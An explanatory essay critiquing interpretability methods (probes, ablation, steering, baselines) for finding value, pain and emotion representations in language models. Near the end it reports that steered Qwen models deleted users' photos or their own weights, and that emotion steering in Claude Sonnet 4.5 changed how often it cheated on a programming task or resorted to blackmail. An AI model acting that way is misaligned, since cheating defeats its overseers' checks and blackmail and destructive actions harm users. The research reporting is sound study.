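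van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, re-examined data from several such studies because the published networks for addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy looked so alike. They trace the likeness to the reference map, which every study reuses. If ℓ is the average pattern of damage and C is the table of correlations between healthy regions, the resulting network is essentially

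$$m = C\,\ell$$

If the activity of two regions correlates at 0.8, damage confined to the first gives the network (1, 0.8), and damage confined to the second gives (0.8, 1). These networks have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the lesions don't overlap. With thousands of regions and lesions scattered across the brain, the resulting network can move closer to whatever pattern dominates C.

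In the same example, subtracting one network from the other gives (0.2, −0.2), which still distinguishes the two conditions. According to *The Default Mode Network and Emotional Processing* (Parihar and Verma, 2026), the method's proponents reply that similar maps can still differ in meaningful ways, that tests across many earlier datasets support specific links between lesions and symptoms, and that the critics analysed procedures most studies don't use. A separate commentary suggests shuffling patients' symptom labels to see how much the maps would differ by chance. Siddiqi, one of the method's defenders, initially shared the worry about similar maps. He told The Transmitter (*Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*) that he eventually became "absolutely convinced that the results were real", and he and his colleagues have completed clinical trials that use the method to choose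 targets for treating anxiety and depression.

Much of the case for a depression circuit rests on agreement between methods. Siddiqi and colleagues combined 461 lesions with 151 magnetic stimulation sites and 101 deep brain stimulation sites, and all three pointed to a common circuit. Parihar and Verma find this persuasive but note that it relies partly on the disputed kind of connection map. If all three sets of sites are analyzed with the same map, some of the agreement comes from the map. The stronger evidence is that a site's connection to the circuit predicted how well stimulation there relieved depression in patients outside the original analysis. A map that looked the same for every condition would not obviously predict this.

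### A language-model feature labelled "pain"

The same calculation applies to language models. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that fires on 90% of passages about pain and 1% of other passages, and labels it "pain". In a test set where half the passages are about pain, a passage that activates the feature has a 99% chance of being about pain. In ordinary text, where perhaps one passage in a thousand is about pain, the chance is 8%, so most passages that activate the feature would be about something else.

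The 1% also depends on which other passages the feature is tested against. A feature that responds to anything medical will look selective for pain when compared with recipes and contracts, but not when compared with descriptions of painless surgery. A "reward" feature might respond to prizes, wanted posters or papers on reinforcement learning. Interpretability researchers can check this more thoroughly than neuroscientists can, because they can run the model on millions of ordinary passages, read a random sample of the ones that activate the feature, and measure its false-positive rate directly.

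Even a perfect score would show only that the feature tracks text about pain. To infer from the feature that the model is averse to something, a researcher would need to know how often the feature fires when the model is averse and how often it fires when the model is not. Labelled text can't provide those rates, so the researcher would need a separate sign of aversion, such as a change in what the model chooses.

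## A small set of neurons that predicts a language model's success

Interpretability researchers were labelling single units by what they respond to well before today's chatbots, and one of the best-known labels is the "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, here in 4,096 units. They then used these units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. All 4,096 together got 92.88% right, and a single unit with a simple threshold got 92.30%. When they held that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote mostly positive or mostly negative reviews.

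Because the two accuracies were so close, Radford and colleagues suggested that this one number held almost everything the network knew about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by taking the unit away from the classifier and training it again on the other 4,095:

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment neuron alone | All units except the sentiment neuron |
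|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

The remaining units did better than the sentiment neuron on all four sets of reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random samples of 100 units each, and most of these samples did better than the sentiment neuron too.

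One unit can be nearly sufficient for a classifier and also nearly irrelevant to it. For example, a unit whose averages for positive and negative reviews lie 2.8 standard deviations apart classifies about 92% of reviews correctly by itself. If 4,095 other units each have a gap of only 0.05 standard deviations, each classifies 51% correctly alone. But if the noise in each unit is independent, those weak units together reach about 94.5% without the first unit.

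Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input, not from the network, so their result concerns where information is available and doesn't contradict the finding that holding the unit at a fixed value changes what the network writes. Research on later models studied directions in activation space instead of single units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment signal across a range of models and tasks, and that intervening on it affects the output. A language model can therefore represent sentiment largely as one variable without having one neuron for it.

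### Training a probe to predict success

To find the coordinates that they call "value neurons", Xu and colleagues trained a probe V to predict success. The probe is a small two-layer network that reads the hidden state at one layer and outputs one number. At the last token of an answer, T, it learns to match the reward r (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). At every earlier token, it learns to match its own prediction one token later. The errors are

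$$\delta_T = r - V(s_T), \qquad \delta_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \quad \text{for } t < T$$

and training makes the sum of their squares as small as possible. The discount factor γ is 0.99999, so it hardly matters here. If the probe outputs 0.4 at one token and 0.7 at the next, the error is about 0.3, and training brings the two predictions closer together. Information about the final result gradually spreads back from the end of the answer to the beginning. Reinforcement learning researchers call this temporal-difference learning.

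Xu and colleagues then tested the probe on new questions, after the model had read each question but before it had written anything. They scored the probe by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

Next, they pruned the probe's inputs. For each coordinate, they added up the sizes of the weights leading from it into the probe. They then removed the coordinates with the smallest totals and left the other weights unchanged. The AUC stayed about the same, and sometimes rose slightly, even when only 1% of the coordinates remained, which is about 36 of 3,584 in the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They found the same pattern in Llama, Phi and Gemma models, and on tests of mathematics, science, coding and following instructions.

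### What the other 99% may contain

The flat curve shows that this probe needs only a few coordinates. The other coordinates may still contain the same information, because adding copies of a signal the probe already uses would improve it little. The original 2017 argument for the sentiment neuron also failed to rule this out.

Xu and colleagues do not report a test like Donnelly and Roegiest's, which here would mean discarding the value neurons and training a new probe on the remaining 99%. If the new probe scored close to 0.5, the signal would be confined to those few neurons. If it scored as well as the original, the signal would be spread widely, and the value neurons would be just one convenient place to read it. A single round might not be enough, since a second small set could carry the same signal. Repeating the test, removing the best remaining 1% each time, would show how many such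 sets there are.

It would also help to know what the probe reads, because the signal is fairly weak before the model starts to answer. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of predicting success in four models, using MATH500 (500 competition problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions):

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| A linear probe on the full hidden state | 0.60 |
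| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.52 |
| Probability of the model's most likely first token | 0.48 |

Question length predicts success surprisingly well, presumably because longer questions tend to be harder. In the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length predicted success better than the value neurons did on both tests, scoring 0.77 versus 0.71 on MATH500 and 0.65 versus 0.63 on ARC. In Gemma, the two nearly tied on MATH500. So the probe may partly rely on question length or other surface signs of difficulty.

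The comparison is also noisy. Xu and colleagues tested on a fifth of each dataset, which is 100 questions for MATH500. With so few questions, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the average gap between the AUCs of value neurons and question length. The value neurons had a small advantage too, because their scores come from whichever pruning ratio worked best. To find out whether the probe detects more than length, researchers could compare questions of equal length or measure how much the probe improves a prediction based on length.

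The signal is stronger at the end of the answer, where the AUC stays mostly above 0.8 on a set of harder technical problems called Minerva Math. By then the hidden state reflects the model's reasoning as well as the question, so question length is a less likely explanation. Answer length might still explain part of the signal, since models often write more when they are stuck.

### The same coordinates in different tasks and models

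If the model had a fixed place for predicting success, probes trained on different tasks should select the same coordinates. Xu and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as the number of coordinates they share divided by the number that appear in either. For GSM8K, which contains school-level math word problems, and ARC, the overlap was above 0.6 in one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model with only 1% of coordinates kept, so about three-quarters of each set also appeared in the other. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.005.

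They also compared a base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with two versions that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. The base model's overlap with each version was about 0.28 or 0.29, which corresponds to about 16 shared coordinates out of 36. Chance would give fewer than one. Reinforcement learning therefore can't have created most of these coordinates' usefulness from scratch.

This is good evidence that the selection isn't random. But a probe may tend to select the same coordinates whatever it is trained to predict, perhaps because those coordinates vary more than the others or carry many kinds of information. A simple control would be to train probes to predict something unrelated, such as whether a question mentions a person, and check whether they select the same 36 coordinates.

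Two tasks could also share coordinates but combine them differently. If success in mathematics is the sum of two coordinates and success in science is their difference, the coordinates overlap perfectly but the two directions are at right angles. A transfer test avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues ran one with Llama-3.1-8B, training the probe on MATH500 and testing it on GSM8K, where it reached an AUC of 0.692. Predicting from question length gave 0.661. The probe's result suggests a partly shared signal, although both datasets are mathematical, and a signal based on difficulty could transfer just as easily.

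### The "dopamine neurons"

A prediction of success can change as a model works. If the predicted chance of a correct answer rises from 0.3 to 0.8 after a paragraph of reasoning, the model has done better than expected, with a prediction error of 0.5 for that step. In animals, many dopamine cells become more active after positive surprises and less active after negative ones. Xu and colleagues looked for coordinates that behave the same way.

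They trained a second probe to predict the error at each paragraph, using an estimate of how much the chance of success had changed. They pruned it by the same method, and again a small set of coordinates did about as well as the full set. For example, coordinate 1,517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter model peaked when the model found the key step in one solution and dipped when the model made a mistake in another.

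Despite these examples, the average relationship between predicted and estimated errors is modest. Across all layers of the smaller model, the correlation was 0.28 when the researchers kept only steps with an error above 0.3, and 0.15 when they also kept steps with errors down to 0.1. The probe still helped models choose between continuations. When three models each wrote four possible continuations at each paragraph break and kept the one the probe scored highest, their average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for the next-best method.

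Xu and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of neuron are connected. When they zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers, coordinate 1,517 lost its pattern of peaks and dips, whereas zeroing a random 20% had little effect. But zeroing only 1% of value neurons in a related model does severe damage, so zeroing 20% would probably disturb almost any signal in later layers.

The comparison with dopamine is also limited because a language model's weights don't change while it answers a question. In the brain, prediction errors help an animal learn by changing what it expects and does next time. These coordinates could affect the model's current answer, but they couldn't cause lasting learning. Xu and colleagues say their terms describe an analogy in computational role and don't establish a biological correspondence.

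### Zeroing the value neurons

The most striking result comes from ablation. Xu and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on MATH500, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally gets 75.2% right:

| Layer | Accuracy without the top 1% of value neurons | Accuracy without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
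| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

In layer 2, the same ablation reduced accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall barely changed.

The model clearly depends on these coordinates when it solves mathematical problems, but it is less clear that it depends on their information about success. Removing a random 1% of coordinates is usually harmless, but the value neurons may differ from random coordinates in other ways, including size. If the 36 value neurons were ten times as large as the other 3,548 coordinates, zeroing them would remove about half of the hidden state's squared length, while zeroing a random 36 would remove 1% on average. A fairer comparison would use coordinates that are just as large but don't predict success.

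Some coordinates in language models are well over ten times as large as the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found values above 2,000 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median was about 0.2. These massive activations appear in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Setting four of them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on a group of tests from 68.95% to 36.75% and left it unable to predict ordinary text. Setting the same four to their average values instead gave an accuracy of 68.94%.

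So these numbers had to be large for the model to work, but they didn't have to vary. Sun and colleagues describe them as fixed biases, which the model stores in its activations and later attention heads use. A researcher who had only zeroed them might have concluded that they carried vital information about each question. Setting the value neurons to their averages would be a simple way to check for the same mistake. If the model still solved problems normally, zeroing would have done its damage by removing a constant rather than a prediction.

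Xu and colleagues compared value neurons with massive activations and other unusual parts of the network. In layer 2, zeroing the massive activations left accuracy on MATH500 at 76.0%. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between hidden states, reduced it to 65.8%, and zeroing the value neurons reduced it to 37.0%. The value neurons in that layer are therefore not just either group under another name.

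But layer 2 may have been too early for this test. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations appear suddenly at one layer, which varies between models, and then persist through later layers. In Qwen3-4B, a different model from the same family, they appear at layer 7. The harmless result in layer 2 is another reason to suspect that the test came too early, since zeroing massive activations where they first appeared wrecked both models that Sun and colleagues tested. Zeroing the value neurons did the most damage in layers 3 and 5, so the comparison is most needed there. Xu and colleagues say future work should address large activations as a possible confound and check whether the probe selects the same coordinates when the model answers the questions again. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but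 do not give its results.

The factual-recall tests make it less likely that zeroing the value neurons broke the model entirely, since a model that could no longer produce sensible text would fail at recall too. But mild general damage can also look selective, because a mathematical solution is much longer than the name of a capital city. If each token had a 0.5% chance of containing a mistake that ruined the answer, a five-token answer would avoid such mistakes 97.5% of the time and a 500-token answer only 8% of the time. Models can correct some of their mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller. Testing factual recall with long answers, or mathematics with very short ones, would distinguish mild general damage from selective damage.

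### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a truly selective ablation may not reveal what a component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, removing one of its 3,510 transistors at a time.

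Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all of them. The remaining 385 were each needed for only one or two. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong would count as a "Donkey Kong transistor".

The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and none is dedicated to a single game. One game may need an operation that the others don't use while starting up. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games. Measuring activity didn't help much either. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although the chip doesn't use them to work out brightness.

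The claim that these neurons encode value rests on two findings. Their activity tracks the model's chance of success, and zeroing them harms some tasks more than others. Both results would also occur if the neurons instead carried information needed for mathematics but not for recall, such as the quantities in a problem or the steps that remain. The model tends to succeed when that information is clear, so a probe could use it to predict success.

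The fall in accuracy from 75.2% to 1.2% looks more like the loss of something needed for the calculation itself than the loss of a success estimate. A student who lost all sense of whether an answer was likely to be right could still multiply. We would expect the student to stop checking doubtful work, or to be equally confident about easy and hard problems.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by writing prompts that differ in only one respect. For example, they could ask a model to solve a problem and separately ask it whether it will be able to. If zeroing the value neurons made the model's forecast worse but not its solution, that would be much better evidence that these neurons represent expected success.

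### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a language model and found that another layer often changed its output to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation after removing individual attention heads, across several model families and sizes and on ordinary training text.

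An attention head might add 2 to the score of the correct next token. If later components add 1.5 more once researchers remove the head, the score falls by only 0.5, a quarter of the head's direct contribution. Researchers can detect this compensation by comparing the head's direct contribution in the intact model with the change in output after its removal.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the last normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream just before the model computes its scores. Removing a component can make the stream shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges everything left. Another part comes from a few MLP neurons. The repair is usually incomplete and varies widely between prompts. It sometimes overshoots, so removing a head raises the score that the head used to support.

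Self-repair is different from the redundancy in the sentiment network, where the other units already contained information about sentiment before the removal. In self-repair, the remaining components change their behavior because of the removal.

These studies removed heads and attention layers, and models may not compensate equally well for missing coordinates. But the studies suggest that an ablation can seem harmless even when the model normally uses the part that was removed. The two factual-recall tests may have held up because recall doesn't use the value neurons, or because later layers made up for the loss. The same uncertainty would apply if an experimenter zeroed the coordinates that the probe discarded and saw no change.

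### Predicting success and wanting it

Even if further tests confirm that a few coordinates carry an estimate of success and that the model uses it, that value would still be expected correctness. Xu and colleagues set the reward by comparing the model's answers with an answer key, then trained a probe to predict it. They could instead have given a reward of 1 to every answer longer than 500 words. If the hidden state contained information about how long the answer would be, the same procedure would have found "value neurons" for length, but few people would conclude that the model values long answers.

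Correctness is a more natural candidate, because reinforcement learning had rewarded some of these models for correct answers. But a system can predict an outcome without favouring it, as a meteorologist predicts rain. The overlap with the base model also suggests that at least part of the signal was present before reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues propose steering the coordinates next, to see how this affects the probe's predictions and the model's performance. It would be most useful to measure behaviour that should depend on expected success. If raising the signal made a model check its work less and express more confidence, without making it worse at arithmetic, the model would appear to use the signal as an estimate of its chances of success. Evidence that it wants to succeed would have to come from its choices, such as giving up points on one task to attempt another that it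 expected to get right.

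## Pain and pleasure in a language model's choices

Researchers have also tested whether language models will give up points to avoid pain or gain pleasure. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The models were told to get as many points as possible. In one version of the game, choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". In another, choosing 2 brought pleasure. The prompts gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, such as "extremely mild". The researchers ran each prompt 50 times.

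Without pain or pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time. Four models made at least one clear trade-off, taking the points when the pain or pleasure was mild and giving them up when it was intense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this for pain but not for pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at every intensity, perhaps because of its safety training. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain.

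Keeling and colleagues accept that a model could make these trade-offs by representing how pain motivates people, without itself being motivated by pain. They suggest that interpretability research could provide evidence either way. Bianco and Shiller pursued this idea using Gemma-2-9B-it, the version of Gemma-2-9B that Google trained to follow instructions.

### How Gemma plays the game

They first checked how Gemma behaves:

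| Condition | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for choosing 3, as a number | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, as a number | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

Gemma gave up a point to avoid even the mildest pain, so it wasn't weighing pain against points. Its response to pleasure depended almost entirely on whether the prompt used numbers or words. If Gemma had one stable scale of good and bad, the two formats should have led to similar choices.

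To measure the choice more finely, Bianco and Shiller subtracted the logit of "3" from the logit of "2". This margin m gives the probability of choosing 2 when only 2 and 3 are considered:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(2) - \mathrm{logit}(3), \qquad P(2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The margin was 1.25 before any intervention, which corresponds to a 78% chance of choosing 2.

### What the words give away

The researchers trained linear probes to tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts, using activity at the last token in each of the first 16 layers. The probes separated the prompts perfectly (AUC of 1.00) starting in the first two layers. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs had an effective AUC of 0.74.

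The gap between these scores is not good evidence that the probes detected anything beyond the words in the prompts. Every prompt contains either "pain" or "pleasure", so a classifier could get every prompt right by looking for one of them. The word-count classifier scored 0.259, which is worse than guessing and suggests a problem with the baseline. The researchers reversed its predictions to get 0.741.

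The probes' perfect scores are also easy to achieve, because Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts. The game has only 36 distinct prompts (ten numbers and eight descriptions each for pain and pleasure), while Gemma's hidden state has 3,584 coordinates. With so many coordinates, a linear probe can almost always separate the two groups of prompts it was fitted to, even if the groups were chosen at random. Bianco and Shiller acknowledge that their scores don't measure how well the probes would work on new prompts.

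Other researchers have tried to remove the verbal cues. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extended the game to rewards and penalties that don't rely on the words "pain" and "pleasure". *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used 96 short scenes that convey an emotion through events and behaviour, without emotion words. Each emotion appears in three topics. Grief, for example, can follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested a similar collection and found that the eight emotions could not be distinguished using a standard dictionary of emotion words. Ordinary words might still reveal the emotion, so a tougher baseline would be a classifier trained on every word in the scenes and tested on scenes about a new topic.

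A classifier can do well at identifying sentences about pain from word meanings alone. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pain direction in 25 models, including Gemma-2-9B. They wrote sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain, and control sentences on topics including fear, bad events and harmless bodily sensations. On held-out sentences, the models' pain directions had AUCs between 0.85 and 1.00. The researchers then repeated the procedure with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context, and got AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88. Evidence that a model represents pain beyond the meanings of single words therefore has to come from the remaining difference in AUC or from other tests.

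### Steering the choice

Bianco and Shiller tested whether Gemma uses the difference between pain and pleasure by scaling their pleasure-minus-pain direction to length 1 and adding multiples of it to the residual stream at the last token in layer 15. Adding 200 times the direction raised the margin by 0.94, which increases the probability of choosing 2 from 78% to 90%. Subtracting the same amount lowered the margin by 1.56, which reduces the probability from 78% to 42%.

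The effect is hard to interpret because threatened pain and promised pleasure both favour the same answer, 2. Steering towards pleasure could make a promised pleasure seem greater, which favours 2, or a threatened pain seem milder, which favours 3. A rise in the margin fits only the first effect. Attaching the pain to 2 and the pleasure to 3 in half the prompts would help distinguish a response to valence from a push towards the digit 2.

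It's also unclear whether steering along this direction matters more than any other push of the same size, because the researchers did not report steering along random directions. They did steer along the direction that the model's final matrix uses to distinguish "2" from "3". This moved the margin by about +50 and −59, which confirms that the method works, but that direction acts on the answer itself. When they repeated the experiment in layers 10 to 15, steering towards pleasure raised the margin in five layers and lowered it in layer 13. If the sign were random in each layer, at least five of the six would match the prediction about 11% of the time.

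Steering had almost no effect at strengths between −2 and +2. The shifts at ±200 average about 0.006 per unit of strength, so a strength of 2 should move the margin by only about 0.01. The published margins mostly change in steps of 0.0625, so rounding would usually hide a shift that small.

### Whether many heads share the effect

The claim that several heads share the influence of pain and pleasure comes mainly from activation patching in layer 14. Bianco and Shiller replaced activity at the last token with the average for pleasure or pain prompts and compared the resulting margins:

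| What they replaced | Pleasure margin minus pain margin |
|---|---|
| Head 0 alone, or head 1 alone | 0 |
| Head 2 alone, or head 3 alone | 0.063 |
| Heads 1 to 3 together | 0 |
| All 16 heads | 0.188 |
| The layer's combined attention output | 0.063 |

Allowing for rounding, every number in the table is zero, one or three times 0.0625, which may be the resolution of the measurement. Many models use a number format called bfloat16, in which values between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of 0.0625, so logits in that range would produce this pattern. Bianco and Shiller do not state the number format, so this is an inference from the published figures. If it is right, heads 2 and 3 each produced the smallest detectable change. A true change of 0.005 could appear as 0.0625 if it crossed a rounding boundary, and a true change of 0.05 might not appear at all.

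The sample also seems to have been very small, because an average over many different prompts would rarely land exactly on a step. In a related test in layer 15, the mean, minimum and maximum margins were identical. The steering results list 38 measurements, two for each of the 19 strengths. The head results may therefore rest on only one or two prompts.

Weak effects everywhere can easily look like a distributed mechanism. Here are three imaginary cases for a layer with 16 heads:

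| Situation | Effect of one head | Effect of all 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| The heads share the influence equally | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| The heads carry copies of the same information | 0 | 1.6 |
| The layer hardly matters | 0 or one rounding step | A few rounding steps |

No single head has much effect in any of the three cases, so only the combined effect distinguishes a shared mechanism from a layer that hardly matters. The published results look most like the last row. Replacing all 16 heads made a difference of 0.188, equivalent to changing the probability of choosing 2 from 77% to 80%. Replacing the combined attention output should have had nearly the same effect, but the difference was only a third as large. Heads 2 and 3 also had no effect when the researchers replaced them together with head 1. Measurement error can make small effects appear across many units, as it can with noisy activation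 differences.

The data don't rule out a concentrated effect either. The researchers tested only heads 0 to 3 individually, so one of the other 12 could account for nearly all of the 0.188.

Bianco and Shiller also examined only 16 of Gemma's 42 layers. Layer 14, which they describe as late, is about a third of the way through the network. Attention heads in later layers can still attend to the words "pain" and "pleasure" earlier in the prompt, so changing the last token in layer 14 may have little effect even if a small group of those heads determines the answer. Bianco and Shiller recommend larger sets of prompts, confidence intervals, a fuller map of the layers, and tests that remove each head in turn. Higher numerical precision would also help.

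### Good news and bad news at different depths

Researchers can avoid choosing among heads by patching the residual stream one layer at a time. Venkatesh did this in *Negative Before Positive* (2026), using three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The study used 100 situations, each with a good, a bad and a neutral version, such as being accepted into a PhD programme, being rejected, or receiving an email about it. Venkatesh ran a model on the neutral version, copied in activity from the good or bad version, and measured how much more the model favoured words like "congratulations" over words like "noted" and "sorry".

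The layer with the largest effect was 14–27% of the way through the network for bad news and typically 53–66% for good news. Venkatesh concludes that positive and negative valence are distinct processes rather than two ends of one axis.

The models responded to more than the topic. In 69% to 85% of situations, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it. Venkatesh compares this with a chance level of 50%, but two independent coin flips would give the right pair of signs only 25% of the time, so the comparison understates the result. However, the models may have been reacting to single words. Venkatesh accepts that words such as "rejected" may be easy to detect in early layers, while good news may require more context.

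The layer with the largest effect also need not be where the model works out whether news is good or bad. Copying the residual stream at every position would give the same output at any layer, because all later computation would match the good or bad run it was copied from. Venkatesh therefore presumably copied one position at a time, as in the paper's heatmaps. Patching should work best in early layers at the word "rejected", before attention heads have passed the information on, and in later layers at the last position. A small difference in strength between these two positions could move the peak across much of the network. The paper also leaves unclear whether the "maximum" effect means the largest change in either direction or the highest value, which matters because bad news lowers the score.

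Layer-level patching can show when information becomes available at a position and where to look for the components that use it, but not how many units carry the information or whether separate systems handle good and bad. For example, a single coordinate running from bad to good could receive negative values from an early component that detects the word "rejected" and positive values from a later one that interprets the whole sentence.

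Some of Venkatesh's own results fit a bipolar scale. Adding the good-news direction to neutral prompts raised the score for at least 92% of them in every model, and subtracting it lowered the score for 70% to 84%. The bad-news direction had the opposite of the expected effect in the Llama model and little effect in the two Qwen models. But the score is a poor measure of negativity, because most of its "negative" words, such as "okay", "fine" and "received", are neutral. A low score could just reflect less enthusiastic wording.

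The good and bad versions share a neutral prompt, so researchers could run a better test on the same data by checking whether the good-minus-neutral and bad-minus-neutral differences point in opposite directions within a single layer.

### Dead salmon and random networks

A basic check on any of these methods is to apply it where there is nothing to find. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some voxels appeared to respond. A scan has about 130,000 voxels, so a threshold that each voxel passes by chance one time in a thousand would produce about 130 false positives. Correcting for the number of tests removed the apparent response.

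*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. In one experiment, BERT, an older language model, processed 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Linear probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment better than guessing. The researchers then replaced BERT's weights with random ones 100 times and trained new probes each time. The probes on the trained model did not do significantly better than those on the random networks at any layer.

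A random network can do well because it still gives every word its own vector. The average of these vectors over a sentence reflects how often each word appears, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. Random networks are therefore a kind of baseline for what can be predicted from words alone, though they also keep the model's architecture. Trained models can beat them. In the same paper, the middle layers of BERT identified parts of speech better than random networks did, and the last layers of another model better predicted where places are on a map.

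The paper recommends calculating how often a random network would do at least as well as the trained one. If k of B random networks do so, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

But random weights test only one alternative, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should name the explanations they want to rule out. For the Gemma study, useful comparisons would include:

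| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe only reads the words in the prompt | Probe a randomly initialised Gemma, using held-out prompts without "pain" or "pleasure" |
| Any large push changes the margin | Steer along many random directions of the same length |
| Any difference between two groups of prompts has this effect | Build directions from prompts divided at random, or from prompts that promise a red or a blue light |
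| The direction favours the digit 2 | Swap the numbers attached to pain and pleasure |

### Steering with stronger controls

Tagliabue and colleagues used several controls of this kind when they steered three Qwen models. They had first fine-tuned the models to stop denying that they have feelings, so the results may not apply to the public versions. They offered the models buttons that would, for example, delete a user's photos or the model's own weights. The models chose these buttons in 0% to 5% of trials without steering and in 51% to 94% when steered with the pain direction, even when the button offered nothing in return. Random directions and a fear direction of the same length had much less effect.

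A random direction of the same length may still disrupt a model less than the pain direction does. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) therefore rescaled random directions until they changed the model's next-token probabilities as much as the pain direction did. Ferrara used these as controls when testing whether models would report the added pain, which they almost never did. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials, although a probe could distinguish added pain from added sadness almost perfectly. In a separate test, the same model had to choose between deleting a user's photos and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photos in about 80% of trials with the pain direction and 29% with a sadness direction.

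These effects on choice are much stronger than those in Gemma, but they don't show that the models were trying to escape something bad, as an animal in pain does when it works for relief. The harmful actions the models chose brought no relief. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction mostly disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm.

Their results also show that how separate pain seems from other kinds of badness depends heavily on the comparison. The cosine between the pain and negative-emotion directions was only 0.21 when the researchers built the pain direction by subtracting a mixture of controls that included fear and negative emotion, but 0.77 when they measured both directions from neutral sentences. The first method removes much of what pain shares with other bad things, so it is useful for finding what is distinctive about pain but can't show whether the models have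 a common scale of good and bad.

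## Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Tagliabue and colleagues compared pain with a handful of other bad states. Comparing many emotions, including pleasant ones, helps in looking for a common scale of good and bad. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a direction for each of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Adding some of these directions to the model's activations changed which activities it preferred and how often it cheated on a programming task or resorted to blackmail.

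### From stories to directions

The words ranged from "happy" and "calm" to "brooding" and "vindictive". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. It had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations and dialogue, without using the word or a direct synonym.

The researchers then ran the model on the stories and recorded the residual stream. They averaged the activity in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then averaged over all the stories for that emotion. This gave a mean m for each emotion e, which they turned into a direction in two steps:

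$$d_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} m_{e'}, \qquad v_e = d_e - \sum_k (u_k \cdot d_e)\,u_k$$

The first step subtracts the average over all 171 emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common. The second removes the part of the result that lies along the directions u in which activity varies most across emotionally neutral text. It uses enough of these directions to account for half of the variation in that text. The second step reduced noise, but the main findings held without it. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

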